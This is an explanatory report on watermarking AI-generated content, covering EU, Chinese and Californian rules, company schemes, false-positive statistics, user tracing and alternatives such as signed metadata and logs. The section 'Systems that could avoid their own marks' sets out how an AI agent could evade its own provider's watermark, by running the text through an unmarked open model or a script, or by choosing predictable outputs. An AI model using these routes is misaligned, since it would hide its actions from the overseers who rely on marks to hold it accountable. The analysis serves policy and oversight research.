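| Time of creation | Encouraged | Not required | Required |
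| Number for the item | Not required | Required | Required |
| User | Not required | Not required | Not required |

None of the three requires the mark to name the user or to carry a large payload in plain text, which has the least room for one. According to TechInformed, California's marking duties do not extend to text, even though its definition of a covered provider includes companies whose systems generate text. China's rules cover text, but the hidden label goes in the file's metadata. The EU requires a watermark in the words themselves, but it only has to carry a yes-or-no signal.

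A watermark that held everything on California's list would need about 86 bits if providers and systems had registered numbers. Ten bits could identify one of a thousand providers, and another ten the system and version. The time to the nearest second takes 32 bits for a range of 136 years, and an identifier for each of 17 billion items takes 34. Google's SynthID-O can hold 86 bits in an unedited picture, but the harshest edits leave only about 70, even with an ideal code. AudioSeal carries 16 bits, which is too few for the item identifier alone.

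The Act avoids this problem by letting the disclosure link to a permanent website instead of containing the information. The mark then needs only enough bits to identify the right entry in the provider's database, which holds the rest. Metadata can easily hold all the fields, but a screenshot removes it, so metadata alone hardly meets the standard of being extraordinarily difficult to remove.

From 1 January 2027, hosting platforms may not knowingly offer generative systems that fail to place these disclosures, according to Mayer Brown. This covers websites where people download model weights, so California will regulate open models where they are distributed. The California Legislature has also extended the law to cameras, phones and voice recorders from 2028. Their makers will have to give users the option of including a hidden disclosure in genuine recordings. TechInformed reports that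 lawmakers were already considering changes to several of the main duties when they took effect.

### What companies have done

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories of the Code, 103 of whom had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image generators. Amazon, Midjourney and DeepSeek are not on the list, but they still have to obey Article 50 if people use their systems' output in the EU.

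Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) explains that Anthropic uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text with its own key. The detector estimates the likelihood that Claude helped write a text. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, or detect whether another company's model was involved. The mark contains nothing about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. In information theory this is called a zero-bit mark, although a positive result identifies the provider because only Anthropic's systems use that key.

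Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to restrict marking to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the mark, including several from before August 2026. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Image files get C2PA metadata instead of a hidden mark, and anyone can check the metadata with a free tool. The text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output.

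Neither document gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Anthropic acknowledges that short, factual and lightly proofread texts may carry too little signal, and that a complete rewrite removes the mark. It says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but if another model did it, the text is still AI-generated and the ideas may still be Claude's. Anthropic and the Commission's guidelines both state that a missing mark does not show that a person wrote the text.

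Google has the widest range of marks. United Nations University notes that SynthID covers text, photos, audio and video, while Claude does not generate audio or video, so Anthropic has less to mark. Google published the code for its text mark in 2024, which let other companies use the method with their own keys. Nvidia adopted SynthID in 2025 for videos from its Cosmos models. However, Google's detector cannot find a mark that Anthropic made with a different key, even if both companies use the same method.

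In 2024, OpenAI announced that it had developed an accurate watermark for text but was still weighing whether to use it. People could defeat the watermark by rewording the text with another model, and OpenAI feared that it would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. By signing the Code, OpenAI has now committed to watermarking text of more than 200 tokens. It has attached C2PA metadata to generated images since 2024.

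There is little independent measurement of whether companies that sign the Code keep their commitments. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the marking duty took effect and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. That figure is a useful baseline, but it does not measure compliance with the law now in force. It also covers only whether systems add marks, which may not survive attempts to remove them. The companies' own robustness tests could fill that gap, but the Code does not require signatories to publish the documentation, only to give it to authorities on request.

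### Requirements and technical tasks

The legal texts rarely distinguish between the tasks that information theory treats separately. The table matches each requirement with the task it presumes.

| Requirement | Technical task | What the task involves |
|---|---|---|
| EU: people can detect that content is AI-made | Detection | A zero-bit mark; under the Code, plain text under 200 tokens is exempt |
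| EU Code: detectors work together by February 2027 | Detection, or a small payload | About 7 bits if a signpost points to one of 103 companies |
| EU Code: marks withstand compression, cropping and paraphrasing | Survival under editing | No minimum detection rate |
| EU Code: companies test against removal, regeneration and copying | Survival under attack, and resistance to forgery | Each company chooses the plausible threats |
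| EU Code: the public can check images, audio and video | Survival under attack | The mark must withstand attackers who can query the detector |
| China: label gives the provider and an item number | Payload and attribution to a provider | Metadata can hold it, so the content needs no hidden capacity |
| California: disclosure gives provider, system, time and identifier | Payload and attribution to a system | About 86 bits in full, or 34 for an identifier that points to a database |
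| California: disclosure is extraordinarily difficult to remove | Survival under attack | Applies as far as technically feasible |
| Naming the user, which none of the three requires | Attribution to a user | 30 bits for a billion users, before any allowance for errors |

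## What the limits mean for holding people and systems accountable

A mark that satisfies the law can still be poor evidence against a student, a customer or a company. Advocates of marking policies claim or imply that a mark proves which system produced the content, that unmarked content probably came from a person, that marks can trace misuse to a user, and that they can keep advanced AI systems answerable for what they write and do.

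*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 US and EU bills and laws from 2022 to the start of 2025. Ten deal with how hard a mark should be to remove. None deals with false positives or forgery, which matter most when someone uses a mark to make an accusation.

### Does a mark prove where content came from?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency comes closest to saying so in its 2024 briefing on elections, which describes a watermark as a way to "mark your content as verifiably originating from you".

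Fábrega and colleagues object that most marks are forgeable, so a company's mark on an offensive picture does not by itself show that the company's model made it. A company also cannot use most marks to prove that a picture is its own, because anyone can take an existing picture and construct a key that fits it. The company could show that its key was not made this way by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the key in advance, but others could still forge its mark.

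Even without a forger, the advertised false-positive rate may be wrong. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested seven text marks and three image marks and found two causes. The first is that many guarantees average over all possible keys, while a company picks one key and uses it for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company using one of those other keys wrongly flags 10%. One of the text marks tested was textGrain, which OpenAI offers to developers and is adding to its coding tool in the EU. Some textGrain keys had false-positive rates well over the advertised 1%, although the average stayed close to it. OpenAI's detector is not public, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt it from a technical report.

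The other cause affects the detector that Google probably uses for SynthID-Text. Like Google's image detector, it sets its threshold by scoring samples of unmarked content, which works only if new content resembles the samples. On Python code, every key exceeded the advertised false positive rate. In tests on code and on screenshots of web pages, the worst of 1,000 keys wrongly flagged more than 40% of unmarked items.

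Dao and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold can fix guarantees that hold only on average over keys. If the average false-positive rate is at most α′δ, then at most a fraction δ of keys can have a rate above α′, because a larger fraction would push the average above α′δ. A company that wants an overall rate of one in 10,000 can set α′ and δ to one in 20,000 each, and flag a text only when its p-value is below one in 400 million. This requires about 15 more bits of evidence than a threshold of one in 10,000, or about 55 more tokens at 0.28 bits each. The fix does not cover detectors calibrated on samples, and Dao and colleagues recommend against using those detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm.

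Large tests also help show how often a detector flags unmarked text by mistake. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes another text mark, tested its detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages. That is enough to check a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, which should produce about 100 false alarms. A rate of one in a million should produce only one, which is too few to measure the rate. The test also covered only one kind of writing.

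A correct match can still mislead, because it shows only that a system took part, not that it was the author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office whose own announcement carries an AI signature because it used Claude to tidy or translate the text. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) points out that Article 50 exempts standard editing, so a provider could leave proofreading unmarked. Visible labels have already caused similar problems. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) reports that Meta changed its policy after users complained that it labelled their real photographs as AI-made because they had used AI tools for retouching.

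When users are careless, a strong match in long, unedited prose is good evidence that a company's system helped to write it. The false-positive problems are empirical, and better calibration can reduce them. A match is not good evidence against a determined forger for most marks now in use. There is no proof that forgery is unavoidable, but the signature-based marks that prevent it survive much less editing.

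### A million documents

How far to trust a match also depends on how common misuse is. Suppose a platform checks a million documents. People misused a marked model to write 10,000 of them (1%) and stripped the mark from half of those. The other 990,000 are honest and unmarked. The detector finds every intact mark. The table shows the results at three false-positive rates. It leaves out the few stripped documents that the detector would flag by chance.

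| | One in 10,000 | One in a million | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Misses | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| False accusations | 99 | about 1 | 9,900 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 98.1% | 99.98% | 34% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million spares 98 innocent people, but the detector still catches only people who left their marks in place, so it misses all 5,000 who stripped them. The lower rate also requires 6.6 more bits of evidence, or about 24 more tokens at 0.28 bits each, so a real detector would miss some of the shorter marked texts it caught before.

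The last column uses the rate that Dao and colleagues took as their advertised standard, and at that rate most accusations are wrong. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through a similar case for detectors that look for natural traces of machine writing. If 100 of 10,000 essays are by AI, a detector that catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the others is right about only 16% of the essays it flags. If half of the essays were by AI, the same detector would be right about 95% of the essays it flags.

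The example is also generous in assuming that all marked documents involve misuse. Suppose 200,000 of the honest documents carry marks because people used AI for ordinary work. The detector correctly flags those too, and only 2.4% of the flagged documents involve misuse. Lowering the false-positive rate can't fix this, because those 200,000 documents do carry marks.

People wrongly accused would find it hard to defend themselves. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test a text for Claude's mark. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) add in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the company calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results. Someone who contests a match therefore has to rely on that company's tools.

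### What a missing mark shows

Some policy implies that unmarked content must be human-made, though few people say so outright and Anthropic and the European Commission both deny it. H 710, a Vermont bill that did not pass, defined a watermark as something that lets a consumer determine whether content is synthetic. A consumer can do that only if a missing mark is evidence that the content is not synthetic.

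Visible labels may also lead readers to trust unlabelled content more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect": when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. In an experiment cited in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims shown with generated images, but more receptive to false claims shown with human-made images. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) warns that unlabelled falsehoods may gain trust because readers assume a person wrote them. A platform that bases visible labels on weak detection could therefore help people who remove the marks from AI content.

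Text watermarks are often hard to detect even when nobody has edited the text. Nemecek and colleagues added Google's published text watermark to answers from two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On programming tasks it did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57. The detector used a simple average score, and the watermark used the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a trained detector or a stronger setting might do better. Nobody outside Google or Anthropic can run the same test on the deployed versions.

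Suppose a marked model wrote half of a set of 200-token texts and people wrote the other half. At these detection rates, a text that the detector does not flag still has a 38% chance of being the model's, down from 50% before the test. The lack of a flag is therefore only weak evidence that a person wrote the text, and it would be weaker still if some of the texts came from unmarked models.

Measured detection rates could improve, but the limits on marking predictable text are mathematically proven. Companies may even switch the mark off for such text, and Nemecek and colleagues note that no company discloses whether it does so or for how much of its output. A missing mark is stronger evidence in images, since SynthID-O's detector found 98% of marks even after the harshest edits in Google's test. Unless someone tried to remove the mark, its absence is fair evidence that this particular system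 did not make the picture.

### From a mark to a user

Utah's S 131, now law, requires certain disclosures to name "the initial author and creator of the content", though not necessarily in a hidden mark. Li and colleagues argue that watermark laws generally presume a mark from which a detector can extract information. Their criticism overstates what the EU's rules require, since a yes-or-no signal satisfies them, but it does apply to a requirement to name the creator.

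A theorem shows that a text can be long enough to reveal a mark but too short to identify the user who generated it. Tracing does work well in small groups. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested twelve marks that carry no payload, giving each of up to 16 accounts its own key. Someone with all the keys could attribute at least 96% of unedited outputs to the right account. But identifying one of 16 accounts takes only four bits. With a million accounts, the 1% false-positive rate allowed for each key would mean that about 10,000 keys matched any given text by chance.

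If the same watermark must both detect AI text and identify the user, its tokens have to be split between the two. In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025), reserving more tokens for detection substantially reduced false positives but left fewer for identifying the user.

Outputs can sometimes be traced to an account without the keys. Aremu and colleagues also trained classifiers on texts that known accounts had published under the green-list method. After training on up to 4,000 examples from each of 16 accounts, a classifier identified the source of a new text 73% of the time, against 6% for guessing. With an image mark, accuracy reached 91%. When all the accounts shared one key, accuracy fell to near chance, so the classifiers were relying on the marks rather than the accounts' subjects or style. Few users publish thousands of texts under a known name, but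 some companies and campaigners do, and the method could link their anonymous writing to them.

Another classifier, trained to recognise a single account, identified all 100 of that account's texts but also wrongly attributed 48 of 1,500 texts from other accounts to it. If the account had written one in every thousand texts, the classifier would make about 32 false matches for each correct one.

Anthropic states that nobody can trace Claude's mark to a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check this, because a company could give each customer a separate key without visibly changing the text. An audit of how the company manages its keys could settle the question.

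Tracing works best against careless users, who generate text under their own accounts and post it unchanged. A determined user can open an account under a false name, use a stolen account, or switch to an open model. A correct match then leads to the wrong person or to nobody. With most marks, anyone who holds a user's key can write text that carries that user's mark, so an investigator with the keys could frame that user.

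### Systems that could avoid their own marks

Marks on the output of advanced AI are also supposed to help people supervise the systems that produce it. Aremu and colleagues describe recent work that puts signals into a model's behaviour to reveal outputs that break a policy. The impossibility theorem casts doubt on whether such marks can keep capable systems accountable, because its attacker needs only to rewrite text and judge its quality, and a capable language model can do both. However, Nemecek and colleagues discuss people who remove marks, so applying the theorem to a model that avoids its own provider's mark is an inference, as is the rest of this argument.

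A model could not remove its own watermark just by rewriting the text, because the program that selects its words would mark the new version too. It would need another tool, such as an unwatermarked open model it can reach over the internet, or a script it writes to rearrange the text. An agent with permission to run code may have both. It would not need the watermark key, but without access to a detector it could not be sure the mark was gone.

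A model can also evade detection by choosing predictable outputs. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, between 25% and 31% of programs were identical, character for character, with and without the mark. A model that put its message into code or stock phrases would leave a detector little to find, and this limit has been proved mathematically as well as measured. Actions usually have even less room for a mark than text does, and outsiders see few of them.

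A mark can still show that a long text found online came from a particular company's models, if the system that produced it was not trying to hide. The mark cannot show whether a user asked for the text or the model produced it unprompted, and responsibility often depends on that. Inside its own service, the company can learn more from a record of what the model received and did than from a mark.

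### The case for imperfect marks

Much of this criticism treats a mark as forensic evidence about one document. Susser and colleagues propose using marks to measure how much AI content circulates, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to follow a disease through a town. A weak detector is good enough for that. Suppose it catches 39% of marked texts, wrongly flags 1% of others, and flags 12% of the posts on a website. The share of marked posts is then

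(12 − 1)/(39 − 1)

or 29%. With 10,000 posts, the standard error is less than one percentage point, although the same detector would be a poor guide to any single post. Susser and colleagues think that such detectors are largely calibrated by construction, which the results of Dao and colleagues contradict. But the estimate tolerates some error: if the true false-positive rate were 3%, it would fall only to 25%. Editing lowers the detection rate, so the method will tend to underestimate.

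Marks also discourage removal because it takes time and most people have no reason to do it. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, replies that even a fairly weak unmarked model can paraphrase a text, and that with a public detector people could keep changing it until the result is negative. This is true of single documents, and a spammer could automate the paraphrasing for millions. But as Susser and colleagues point out, thousands of separate users will not all do this. Many also could not tell whether they had succeeded. After Anthropic announced its mark, a tool advertised as removing it collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, Nemecek and colleagues report, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

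Imperfect marks are perhaps best suited to keeping AI output out of training data. Fábrega and colleagues list training models on other models' output among the problems that prompted interest in marking. A developer who filters web pages can accept a false-positive rate of 1%, because a mistake discards one page and accuses nobody. At the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, such a filter would remove more than a third of marked 200-token pages and more than half of marked 400-token pages. However, the developer would need access to every company's detector, and the filter would miss paraphrased text and output from unmarked models.

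The main argument against relying on marks is that they can take the place of harder decisions. Susser and colleagues fear that policymakers will treat them as a quick fix because they are cheap and hardly noticeable. Fábrega and colleagues add that people committed fraud, plagiarism and political deception long before AI, so knowing that a machine wrote something often does not settle whether it is harmful. Banning removal also has drawbacks. Seven of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues studied would ban it, and only one, in Ohio, limited the ban to people who intend to conceal that AI made the content. The others could make it an offence to compress a picture or test how robust a mark is.

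### Signed files, stored logs and named agents

Three other methods can supply some of the evidence that marks cannot. Signed metadata, such as C2PA's Content Credentials, is a digitally signed statement about a file's origin. A stored log lets a provider search its past outputs for one that resembles a suspicious text or picture. An agent identifier is a name or number that an AI agent presents when it contacts a website or another program, ideally with a signature. The claims below about logs and agent identifiers are mostly inferences from how searching and digital signatures work.

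| | What it proves | Who must cooperate | How it fails | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Who signed the statement, and that nobody has changed it since | The tool that makes the file, and every site that handles it | A screenshot or conversion removes it; a dishonest signer can sign a false statement | May reveal the author, time or place |
| Stored log | That a provider's system produced a very similar output, and for which account | The provider, who must keep the log and search it honestly | Heavy rewriting, deleted records, open models | The provider keeps private conversations |
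| Agent identifier | Which registered key made a request | The agent's operator, a registry and the sites it visits | The agent leaves it out, or someone steals or lends the key | Sites can link one agent's visits |

Metadata with a valid signature gives near-certainty rather than the probability a mark gives, but it is much easier to remove. Susser and colleagues explain that to deter removal, platforms would have to treat unsigned content as suspect, so cameras and human authors would have to sign content too. The US standards agency NIST warns that authors who want to sign as themselves will have to obtain and look after their own keys, which many people will find difficult. Nemecek and colleagues note that metadata and marks can also contradict each other after editing. A court would then have to decide which to believe.

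Logs avoid the limits on hidden capacity because the provider keeps the information in a database and only has to recognise the output. A one-line answer with no room for a mark can still be in the log, though thousands of users may have received the same line. A search that compares meanings as well as words may also find a paraphrased text, but it risks matching text that someone else wrote independently on the same subject. Storage need not be the main obstacle for text, since a billion replies a day at two kilobytes each come to two terabytes. The greater problem is that a leak or a court order can expose every conversation. Aremu and colleagues see an advantage in the log staying with the provider, because a mark goes wherever the text goes and anyone with the right key can read it.

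An agent identifier without a signature is an unverified claim. Susser and colleagues compare forged marks to the User-Agent string, the text browsers send to identify themselves to websites, which they often fake. A signature prevents such forgery if the operator keeps the key safe. It links a purchase or a message to a registered operator even when the action had only one sensible form and so left no room for a mark. An investigator would still need the operator's log to learn who gave the instruction. An identifier that changes with each visit would make it harder for websites to track, while the registry could still link it to the operator.

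An operator who wants to stay anonymous can leave out an agent's identifier, just as a user can strip metadata or run an open model that keeps no log. Websites can refuse agents that do not identify themselves, which doesn't require detecting anything in the content. But an agent can pose as a person, so a strict site would have to ask its human visitors to identify themselves as well.
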